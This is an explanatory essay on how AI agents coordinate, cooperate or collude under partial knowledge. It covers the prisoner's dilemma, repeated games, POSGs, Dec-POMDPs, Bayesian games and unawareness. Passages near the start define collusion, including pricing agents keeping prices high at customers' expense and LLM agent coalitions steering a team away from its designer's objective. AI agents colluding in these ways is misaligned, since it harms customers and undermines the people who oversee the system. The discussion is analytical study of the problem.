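# How AI Agents Cooperate or Collude When They Only Partly Know Their Environment and Its Rules

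## Four kinds of joint behaviour and four kinds of missing knowledge

In a multi-agent system, two or more agents act in the same environment, and the result for each depends on what the others do. An agent here is a program that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal, such as the software that drives a car, an algorithm that sets prices in an online shop, or a large language model (LLM) that edits a codebase alongside other models. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed into an action. Its payoff is a number that expresses how well an outcome serves its goal. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose payoffs depend on other parties' choices.

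Agents rarely know everything about the environment they share. A driverless car cannot see round a corner, and a pricing algorithm usually has no access to its rival's code. These gaps affect whether agents work together and make it harder for an outsider to judge what the agents are doing.

### Coordination, collision avoidance, cooperation and collusion

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the agents' interests agree. The usual example is drivers choosing which side of the road to drive on. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

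| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on the left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives on the right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Neither driver has any reason to avoid a match, so the only difficulty is choosing which match to make. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that communication largely removes this difficulty, because one agent can announce its action and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying. Without communication, the agents have to rely on conventions, and these can clash. The same researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the US practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).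 The researchers created the clash on purpose, so the result is evidence of how much damage a mismatch does once it exists, but not of how often mismatches arise on real roads.

A collision occurs when two or more agents take the same space or resource at the same time, to the cost of each. Take two cars that meet at a single-lane bridge, with invented payoffs:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
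| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |

Here the agents share an interest in avoiding a crash but differ over who crosses first. Because a crash is so much worse than waiting, the case is close to pure coordination, and Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on one road that way. Two coding agents that overwrite the same file have a similar problem, though the outcome in the bottom-right cell is less severe.

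Cooperation is harder. It means acting for joint benefit when an agent could gain, at least at once, by not doing so. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, for which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, use these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, yet both earn more when they both cooperate (3 each) than when they both defect (1 each). Two farms that share a well face roughly these payoffs when each can profit from drawing more than its share.

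Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved and harms others or breaks the rules they were given. It needs no new table, only an extra column. Suppose two sellers can each keep a high price ("cooperate") or undercut ("defect"), and add a made-up payoff for their customers:

| Prices | Seller A | Seller B | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A high, B low | 0 | 5 | 3 |
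| Both low | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Two sellers who hold the high price are cooperating with each other in the full sense of the word, since each passes up an immediate 5 for a shared 3, but from their customers' side this is collusion. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) is mainly about getting AI agents to cooperate, but it acknowledges in a footnote that the question of when learning systems come to cooperate also matters to someone who wants to prevent it. A method for making agents better cooperators may therefore make them better colluders too, unless it takes account of the third column.

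Writers on AI disagree somewhat about what must be wrong with agents' conduct for it to count as collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) requires only that the agents cooperate in an undesired manner. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses an earlier definition that requires joint benefit at a victim's expense, but not secrecy or intent, because the harm exists without them. That paper would let the platform's operator, not the agents, decide what counts as harm. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing teams of LLM agents, doesn't require an outside victim. It defines collusion as a coalition of two or more agents steering the team away from its designer's objective while still taking part in the team's procedure. The definition used here covers both harm to customers and subversion of the team's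 task.

Economics and law also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they reach the same result by watching and matching each other's moves. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for programs, which may communicate in ways very unlike ours and may make the same choices simply because they have a common origin.

The same report sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by asking whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives agree.

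| Failure | Is cooperation wanted? | Agents' objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Yes | The same, or nearly | Two cars trained on different yielding rules |
| Conflict | Yes | Partly opposed | Both farms drain the well |
| Collusion | No | Usually partly opposed, sometimes the same | Both sellers hold the high price |

In this scheme, "conflict" covers every outcome in a mixed-interest setting where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. A price war between two sellers counts as conflict if only the sellers' payoffs matter, because each would get 3 instead of 1 if both kept prices high. If customers' payoffs count too, the price war is not a failure, since any move away from low prices would leave customers worse off. The agents behave identically in both cases, so the classification depends on a prior judgement about what the system is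 for. Hammond and colleagues treat failures caused by plain incompetence or security holes separately.

### What an agent may not know

An agent may not know the current state of the world. For example, the buyer of a used car cannot observe the condition of the engine, while the seller often can. Hammond and colleagues cite the economist George Akerlof's point that a sound car may then go unsold because the buyer cannot rely on the seller's claim that it is sound.

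An agent may also not know how actions lead to results and payoffs. A pricing algorithm new to a market can observe every rival's price without knowing how many customers it would lose by raising its own price ten per cent. Game theorists have traditionally assumed that players know the whole payoff table. Researchers who study learning agents mostly assume that an agent doesn't know even its own payoff function and only receives a payoff after each action.

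An agent may also not know which rules are in force. According to *Memorix* (2026), which describes how LLM agents receive stored information, the software around an agent loads designated rule files in full before work starts, but the agent sees ordinary files only if it opens them. Suppose a software project forbids changes to a certain folder, but states this only in an ordinary file. An agent that never opens that file is still bound by the rule but doesn't know about it.

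Finally, an agent may not know the other agents' aims and policies. In bargaining, a buyer rarely knows the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller rarely knows the most the buyer would pay. Each can hold out for a better price and risk a refusal, so they sometimes miss deals that would have suited both. Hammond and colleagues note that more capable agents will not necessarily fix this, because each side has a reason to hide its limit.

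These gaps call for different remedies. A better sensor may reveal the state of a road but not what another driver intends, and trial and error can teach an agent the effects of its actions without revealing a rule that nobody has yet enforced. An agent may also be unable to tell which gap it faces. When a seller's sales drop, the cause may be weaker demand, which is a fact about the state, or a rival's secret discount, which is a fact about the rival's policy. If the seller cannot tell which, it does not know whether there is anything to retaliate against. Formal models of hidden information, chiefly the partially observable stochastic game, represent this uncertainty by giving each agent its own incomplete signal.

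### Equilibrium and the threat of retaliation

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The road table has one equilibrium where both drivers keep left, one where both keep right, and a third where both toss a coin and average 5. At the bridge, it is an equilibrium for either car to go while the other waits. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection.

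An equilibrium can be poor even when the agents' interests nearly coincide. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower level, or 2 each in a tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. Undercutting the other agent is profitable in this way at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is quality 0, with a payoff of 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that optimise only an agent's own payoff to end up there.

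Repetition can change this, because a policy can then make today's action depend on what happened earlier, and so reward and punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that know which round is the last gain nothing from cooperating in it, so they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The usual model therefore has no known end. It weights payoffs by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is how much an agent values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. δ can also be interpreted as the probability that the interaction continues for another round, as in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023). The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ).

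The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. Write T for the payoff from cheating on a cooperating partner, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, the punishment. An agent that keeps cooperating earns R in every period, worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that cheats earns T once. Its partner then defects for ever, and the cheat's best reply is to defect as well, so it collects P from the next period on:

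T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. With the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues then raise the cheating payoff to 10, which raises the threshold to 7/9, or about 0.78. The agents must therefore expect the game to last at least 2 rounds in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The threat is also credible, because once both agents defect for ever, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. The same reasoning applies to the two sellers, for whom "cooperation" means charging the high price. Researchers dispute whether the high prices set by actual algorithms depend on such a threat.

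The condition assumes that each agent sees what the other did, knows the payoffs and is sure that its partner is playing grim trigger. Andres relaxes the last assumption. If an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, the payoff from cooperating alone also matters. That payoff is 0 in the table above and is not in the formula. For these payoffs, his model raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. In his laboratory experiments with human subjects, a higher payoff for the lone cooperator increased cooperation. Letting the subjects communicate raised cooperation overall, but the lone cooperator's payoff still mattered, which fits his view that talk reduces doubt without removing it. Partners may also differ in patience, in which case grim trigger works only if every player's discount factor meets the threshold. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on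 the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies what happens when neither player knows the other's discount factor.

Even the memory a strategy needs can make cooperation fragile. Grim trigger never uses its punishment while cooperation lasts. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) shows that if each internal state of a policy reduces an agent's payoff, however slightly, the agent does better to delete the unused punishment, and the equilibrium collapses. In the paper's remedy, both agents begin with a fixed run of mutual defection, a sort of password, before they settle into cooperation. The punishing states are in use from the start, so neither agent can drop them without a loss. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the paper's formula allows cooperation up to a deduction of one third of a payoff unit per state.

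Patience also does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at any discount factor, and the folk theorems show that sufficiently patient agents can sustain a vast range of outcomes between constant defection and full cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld also warn that the boundary between sustaining cooperation and failing to can be abrupt. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, players on a social network hear of one another's defections, and the largest group that can sustain cooperation can drop from everyone to no one as the parameters change gradually.

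### How a Q-learning agent and an LLM agent choose

Equilibrium analysis describes which policies could be stable but does not explain how a program arrives at them. Most experiments on this question use one of two kinds of agent.

A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the long-run discounted payoff of taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. Usually it takes the action with the highest entry, and now and then it picks one at random so as to keep testing the alternatives. After each action it receives a payoff r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the entry:

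Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new situation and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose a seller's entry for undercutting stands at 20. It undercuts and earns 5, but its rival has cut prices too, and the best entry in the new situation is only 12. With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 20 towards 5 + 10.8 = 15.8 and ends at 19.58. The agent has no payoff table and no concept of a rival, yet undercutting now looks slightly less attractive. In a fixed environment, Q-learning provably finds the best policy, provided that it keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. That guarantee lapses when the other agent is learning as well, because each then faces an environment that the other keeps changing.

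An LLM agent usually has no such table, and its weights stay fixed as it works. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes its policy as a probability distribution over actions, given its standing instructions, its current observation and whatever it retrieves from memory. The model generates text until it writes a call to a tool, for instance to open a file or post a price. Software then runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes the same loop formally, stresses that the observation covers only part of the environment's state. Because the weights are fixed, experience changes the agent's behaviour through the text it reads, and rewording an instruction can change its policy just as changing a payoff can. Researchers have to infer the agent's discount factor, the weight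 it gives to the future, from its choices. Because it samples those choices, one run is seldom enough.

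## Models of interaction under partial knowledge

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round is the same game, but most shared environments change as agents act in them. For example, if two farms pump heavily from a well today, they will find less water in it tomorrow. Game theorists model this with a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. At each step, the environment is in one of several states. The agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent receives a payoff that depends on the state and everyone's actions. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and those actions. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

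Suppose the well is either full or low, and heavy pumping by both farms takes it from full to low with probability 0.8. A farm's policy can then be a short table, such as "pump heavily when the well is full and lightly when it is low". Each farm knows the water level, this probability and both farms' payoffs, so it only has to work out what the other farm will do.

### Adding private observations

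Now cover the well, so that each farm has only its own unreliable gauge. This is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it as a tuple, which is an ordered list of ingredients:

⟨ I, S, b⁰, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ} ⟩

The braces mean there is one such item for each agent i. The test case is a radio channel that two senders share. Each sender can hold one message at a time, and if both transmit in the same step, the messages collide and neither gets through.

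| Symbol | Meaning | In the radio problem |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agents, numbered 1 to n | Two senders |
| S | The possible states | Which senders have a message waiting |
| b⁰ | The probability of each starting state | For instance, both certainly have a message |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Send, or don't send |
| Oᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | "Collision" or "no collision", sometimes wrongly |
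| P | The probability that a joint action (one action per agent) in a given state leads to a given new state and a given set of observations | After a successful transmission, sender 1 gets a new message with probability 0.9 and sender 2 with probability 0.1 |
| Rᵢ | Agent i's payoff for each state and joint action | 1 when a message gets through, otherwise 0 |

P describes both how the state changes and what the agents observe. It gives the joint probability of all their observations, so it can represent errors that the agents share, such as when fog obscures the view from two cars at once.

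An agent in a POSG doesn't see the state, so its policy maps its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, to an action. The agents play for a number of steps called the horizon, and each tries to maximise the sum of its payoffs, or a sum discounted by δ if the game has no fixed end. When both senders start with a message, the best pair of policies over four steps gets an average of 3.89 messages through, out of a possible 4.

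The same seven components can describe sellers who see only noisy signals of a rival's price, or a social dilemma in which a hidden state makes defection hard to tell from bad luck.

### Agents that share one reward

Both senders in the radio problem receive the same payoff. A POSG with this property, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. (The planning literature calls payoffs "rewards".) Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the two names describe the same mathematical object and differ only in the question asked about it. When the agents share one payoff, a best joint policy exists and researchers try to find it, but when payoffs differ, usually no joint policy is best for every agent, so they look for equilibria instead.

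When agents share the same payoff, a best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that raised one agent's payoff would raise everyone's. But a Nash equilibrium may not be a best joint policy. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 100 if they both choose 1, nothing if they both choose 0, and −10 if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone goes from 0 to −10. This is still true if the 100 becomes a million, so agents with identical interests can get stuck at an outcome far worse than the best one.

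### The tiger problem

The usual small example of a Dec-POMDP is the two-agent tiger problem, which Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) describe in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*. Two agents stand in a hallway with two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a treasure is behind the other. At each step an agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If the agents open the same door together, the reward for the treasure is larger and the penalty for the tiger is smaller than if one agent opens it alone.

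The agents cannot talk or see each other's actions. They do not observe their own payoffs either, so the tiger can attack an agent without the agent noticing. Oliehoek and colleagues concede that this is unnatural. Payoffs are hidden because seeing them would give the agents information about the state, and the model's observations are supposed to include all such information.

After each agent has listened once, there are three possibilities:

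| What the agents heard | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both heard the correct side | 0.85 × 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| They heard different sides | 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 | 0.255 |
| Both heard the wrong side | 0.15 × 0.15 | 0.0225 |

Suppose agent A hears the tiger on the left and is now 85% sure that it is there. Agent B heard it on the same side only if both agents were right or both were wrong, which has probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. So A is less sure of what B heard than of where the tiger is.

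Listening again widens the gap. If A hears the tiger on the left a second time, its confidence in the tiger's position rises to 0.7225/0.745, or about 97%, but the chance that B has also heard left twice is only about 70%. Suppose both agents listen twice, then open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side and keep listening if they did not. When A opens the right-hand door, there is a 25.5% chance that B is still listening and a 4% chance that B is opening the left-hand door. Whether A should open a door depends on these probabilities and on how much worse it is to act alone.

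A single agent facing the tiger can replace the sequence of sounds it has heard with its current probability that the tiger is on the left. With two agents, A and B, that probability is not enough. As Garrido-Merchán explains, A needs a probability for each combination of the tiger's position and B's history, because B will act on its history. B's beliefs about A's history also matter, as do A's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. An outside observer with both agents' observations could compute one joint belief for the pair, but neither agent has both sets of observations during play.

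Better information about the world may also be useless if agents cannot match their actions, and ignoring accurate sensors may then be optimal. In Garrido-Merchán's simpler variant, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each receive one private signal, correct with probability 0.8, before entering a door. They score 10 if both choose correctly and −10 if both choose wrongly, and they incur a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, following the signals yields an average score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, the average falls to −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. Ignoring the signals becomes the better strategy once the penalty exceeds 18.75. A planner who saw both signals would average 6 in either case.

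### Why planning for two agents is so hard

Dec-POMDP researchers usually assume that a planner with the full model computes every agent's policy in advance and that the agents then carry out their policies separately. In the tiger problem, a deterministic policy specifies one of three actions for every sequence of sounds an agent might have heard. Over h steps there are 2ʰ − 1 such sequences, so an agent has 3^(2ʰ − 1) possible policies.

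| Steps | Sequences of sounds | Policies for one agent | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

A problem with many candidate solutions may still have a shortcut. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that no general shortcut reduces the work to polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. They asked whether some joint policy reaches a given total payoff within a horizon shorter than the number of states, and showed that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems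 are the hardest in the class. Showing that the question is in NEXP is the easy half of the proof, because exponential time is enough to write down a joint policy and compute its value.

For the other half, they took a tiling puzzle that was already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle gives a set of tile types, rules for which types may be neighbours, the type for the corner cell and the width of a square grid, and asks whether a valid tiling exists. Since the width is written in binary, thirty digits can describe a grid more than a billion cells wide. The proof turns the puzzle into a game for two agents:

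1. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own cell.
3. Both lose a point if the two cells are the same and the types differ, if the cells are neighbours and the types clash, or if the corner cell gets the wrong type. Otherwise they lose nothing.

Neither agent knows which cell the other has seen. They are certain to lose nothing only if both policies contain the same valid tiling of the entire grid, so deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists means solving the puzzle. The problem is hard because the information is divided between two agents. A single agent that saw both cells could name two tile types that fit each other, whether or not the whole grid can be tiled.

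Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman expected exact methods to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, the kind of growth shown in the table above. The same question for one agent with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably hard, but it can be solved in at most exponential time. Oliehoek and colleagues note that the Dec-POMDP with no fixed horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

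These results concern exact solutions to the worst cases, and special structure can make planning much easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the state and each agent's own part of the state and observations develop independently of the other's actions. Without such structure, exact planning soon runs out of memory. On the radio problem, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues found that a brute-force search completed three steps before filling two gigabytes of memory. Their algorithm, which discards policies that can never be better than the alternatives, completed four, although it kept only about 1% as many policies. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) give up the guarantee of an optimal policy to reach longer horizons, partly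 by having agents remember only a window of recent observations.

### Unknown payoffs and rules: Harsanyi's types

In a POSG the agents may not see the state, but they know every probability in P and every payoff in R. Real sellers seldom know so much about each other. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) considered two competing firms that don't know each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on.

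Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding an imaginary lottery at the start of the game. Nature draws a type for each agent, which contains whatever the agent knows privately, such as its costs and what it has learned about its rival. Each agent sees only its own type, but they all know the probabilities of the lottery. This turns uncertainty about which game they are in into uncertainty about a random draw within a known game. A policy in this Bayesian game assigns an action to each type the agent might have. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, every agent, whatever its type, does the best it can on average, given its beliefs about the other agents' types.

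Garrido-Merchán works through a case in which a firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market and an incumbent decides whether to fight it. The entrant is strong with probability 0.6 and otherwise weak, and only the entrant knows which. Each cell lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong entrant enters** | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| **Weak entrant enters** | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |
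| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

If both types enter, fighting earns the incumbent 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 on average, while accommodating earns it 1. The incumbent therefore accommodates, so both types want to enter. A weak entrant gets 2 only because enough entrants are strong. With the same payoffs but fewer than a third of entrants strong, the incumbent would fight when both types entered, and this equilibrium would disappear.

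The same scheme covers unknown rules. Harsanyi treats a forbidden or unavailable action as one with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it, so doubt about a rule becomes doubt about a payoff. Suppose a coding agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its project's rules forbid edits to a certain folder. If a permitted edit is worth 10 and a forbidden one −100, an edit is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 on average, so the agent should leave the folder alone. All the agents can use such averages if none of them knows the rule, as in this example. If an agent knows the rule, that knowledge is part of its type.

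Mathematically, a type is a hidden state that nature draws once and one agent can see, so a POSG can include types as part of S. When there are several agents, an agent may also try to hide its type from the others, for example by passing up an immediate payoff to avoid revealing what it wants. An agent on its own never has a reason to do this.

The construction depends on the common prior, the assumption that all the agents agree on the probabilities of the lottery. *Data as Commodity* (2025) points out that any difference in the agents' beliefs must then come from a difference in information, not from different views of how the world works. Two agents with a common prior would not knowingly make a purely speculative bet with each other, because each would take the other's willingness to bet as evidence that the bet is unfavorable. The paper therefore cannot use types for its own market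 in data, where some participants rule out what is actually the case. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, extend an earlier theorem to infinitely many types. The original theorem states that, with finitely many types, a common prior that gives every type positive probability exists exactly when there is no bet that all the agents would accept. From their extension, they conclude that a "real" common prior is not necessarily a meaningful notion.

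The common-prior assumption looks doubtful for AI agents trained by different developers. Garrido-Merchán compares the prior to the population of partners an agent meets in training, and two developers need not use the same population. Games can still be analyzed without a common prior. Harsanyi extended the theory to inconsistent beliefs, and *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) replaces the common prior with a weaker condition. Roughly, every agent must assign probability zero to any event that has probability zero under a single reference distribution in which the agents' types are independent.

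### Actions and rules an agent has no concept of

An agent can assign a probability to a rule only if it has thought of that rule. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) point out that Harsanyi's method and related methods require every agent to be aware of every possible move. But customers may not realise they can lodge a complaint, and an army may face a technology it has never imagined.

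In their example, agent A can stop the game, which gives both agents 1, or pass the move to agent B. B then has two options. One gives A 0 and B 2. The other is B's best reply and is better for A than stopping. In a Nash equilibrium, A passes and B takes this second option. But if A is unaware that the second option exists, it expects 0 from passing and stops. The usual test of an equilibrium is whether A would keep its policy if it knew B's, which makes no sense when B's policy contains a move that A cannot conceive of.

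Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game with a collection of games. One is the game as the modeller sees it, and the others are the versions that some agent takes to be the true game in some situation. A generalised Nash equilibrium gives each agent a policy for every game it might believe is the true one, and each policy must be a best reply within that game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

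Unawareness can look like a belief that something has probability zero, and in this example A would stop in either case. The two differ once B makes the surprising move. An agent that had considered the move and dismissed it at least has a description of what comes next, while an unaware agent has to enlarge its picture of the game before it can reason about what follows. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, call unawareness a "lack of conception" as opposed to a lack of information. They represent it with a forest of game trees, in which an agent at a point in the full tree may think it is in a smaller tree with some branches missing. Such an agent can reach a point it cannot explain using its own tree, and it may then invent a false past to account for it. Foo and Schipper need a separate condition to exclude these delusions.

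When agents discover something unexpected about the game, they are no longer playing the game they had planned for. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) therefore adapts self-confirming equilibrium, in which nothing the agents observe during play contradicts their beliefs. Play can reach this equilibrium once the agents have stopped discovering new features of the game, even if some remain undiscovered.

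Agents can also be aware that they are missing something. Halpern and Rêgo model this with a "virtual" move, which stands for an action the agent cannot describe. The agent assigns the move a rough payoff, much as a chess program evaluates a position it has no time to search further. For example, a coding agent that has never opened its project's rule file may still know that projects usually have one. It can then estimate how much worse it might do by not knowing a rule, and look for the file. Games extended with norms cover a related case, in which an agent knows that there are rules and has to infer them from how others behave.

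### Planning with a known model and learning an unknown one

Planning means computing a policy from a known model, while a learning agent starts without the model and must find a good policy by acting. An agent with a prior over possible models can turn learning back into planning by treating the true model as one more hidden state. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an agent with three pulls on two slot machines. One pays 1 half the time, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Both machines pay 0.5 on average at first, yet the best plan starts with the unknown machine and earns 1.67 in total on average, against 1.5 for always pulling the known one. The extra 0.17 comes from using what earlier pulls reveal to choose later ones.

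Most learning agents have no such prior and adjust their policies as they receive payoffs. Q-learning's convergence guarantee for a fixed environment no longer holds once the other agents learn too, and an agent's stored experience becomes outdated as the others change their behavior.

A better learning rule can only partly fix this. An agent that doesn't know its rivals' aims has to use an uncoupled rule, which depends on its own payoffs and the others' observed actions but not on the others' payoffs. Garrido-Merchán presents a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no uncoupled rule that adjusts smoothly, without memory or randomness, leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one. But an uncoupled rule that remembers two rounds and sometimes acts at random can settle on an equilibrium in every game that has an equilibrium without randomised policies.

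Learners may also circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Under regret matching, an agent plays each action in proportion to how much more it would have earned so far by always playing that action. When two such agents play rock-paper-scissors, their policies keep cycling. However, the average frequencies of the three actions over 20,000 rounds are 0.334, 0.329 and 0.337, close to the equilibrium of one third each. Inspecting only the final policies would therefore give a misleading picture of how the agents had played.

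Agents can also settle into stable behavior that gives them a poor result. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a game with two equilibria, worth 3 and 4 to each agent, and computes that a standard noisy learning rule ends up at the one worth 3 with probability 0.99995 as the noise becomes small. This happens because that equilibrium is safer if the partner errs.

Some guarantees are possible for games with helpful structure. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies potential games in which agents learn separately and see only part of the state. In a potential game, a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy, so when one agent improves its own payoff, the value of that function rises. The paper also assumes that an agent's actions can affect other agents' payoffs but not their states or observations. Two cars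 on one road violate that assumption, and so do the tiger agents, because the tiger may change places after either of them opens a door. None of these theorems rules out particular learners settling in a particular game, so researchers mostly have to run two Q-learning agents to find out where they will end up.

The table compares the standard version of each model, with learning as a last row.

| Model | State of the world | Effects of actions and payoffs | Rules in force | Other agents' aims and policies |
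|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic game | Visible to all | Known | Known | Aims known; policies must be predicted |
| POSG | Hidden; each agent gets its own signal | Known | Known | Aims known; others' observations hidden |
| Dec-POMDP | Hidden, as in a POSG | Known | Known | Aims shared and policies planned together; others' observations hidden |
| Bayesian game | Can be part of a type | Uncertain, with agreed probabilities | Uncertain, treated as uncertain payoffs | Aims hidden in types, with agreed probabilities |
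| Game with unawareness | Some possibilities may be missing from an agent's picture | Some actions may be missing | An agent may have no concept of a rule | An agent may misjudge which game others think they are playing |
| Learning without a model | Visible or hidden | Unknown at first; estimated from experience | Learned only if breaking them affects payoffs or observations | Usually unknown, and changing if the others also learn |

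## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners and divided information

Planners for Dec-POMDPs compute all the agents' policies together, and most learning agents practise with the partners they will later work with. But a driverless car meets cars from other makers, and a coding agent may share a project with another company's model. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately trained agents to work together without first practising together or agreeing on how to act. Their developers may agree beforehand on a general training method, as long as it contains nothing specific to the task.

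### Why agents that train together develop private conventions

The usual way to train a cooperative team is self-play, in which the same agents practise together throughout. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a small game to show what goes wrong. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the cell for their pair of actions.

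| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **A plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **A plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, both agents learn to play 1 or both learn to play 2, for a payoff of 2. The game favours neither action, so the one each training run settles on is random. An agent from a run that settled on 1 gets a payoff of −2 with an agent from a run that settled on 2. In a large population split evenly between the two, the average payoff is 0. Agents that always played 3 would get a payoff of only 1, but they would get it with every partner.

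More practice together doesn't help a pair of agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In a competitive game, an agent keeps meeting new situations because its opponent gains by exploiting its weaknesses. In a cooperative game, neither agent gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, so once a pair has found one, it stops encountering the alternatives.

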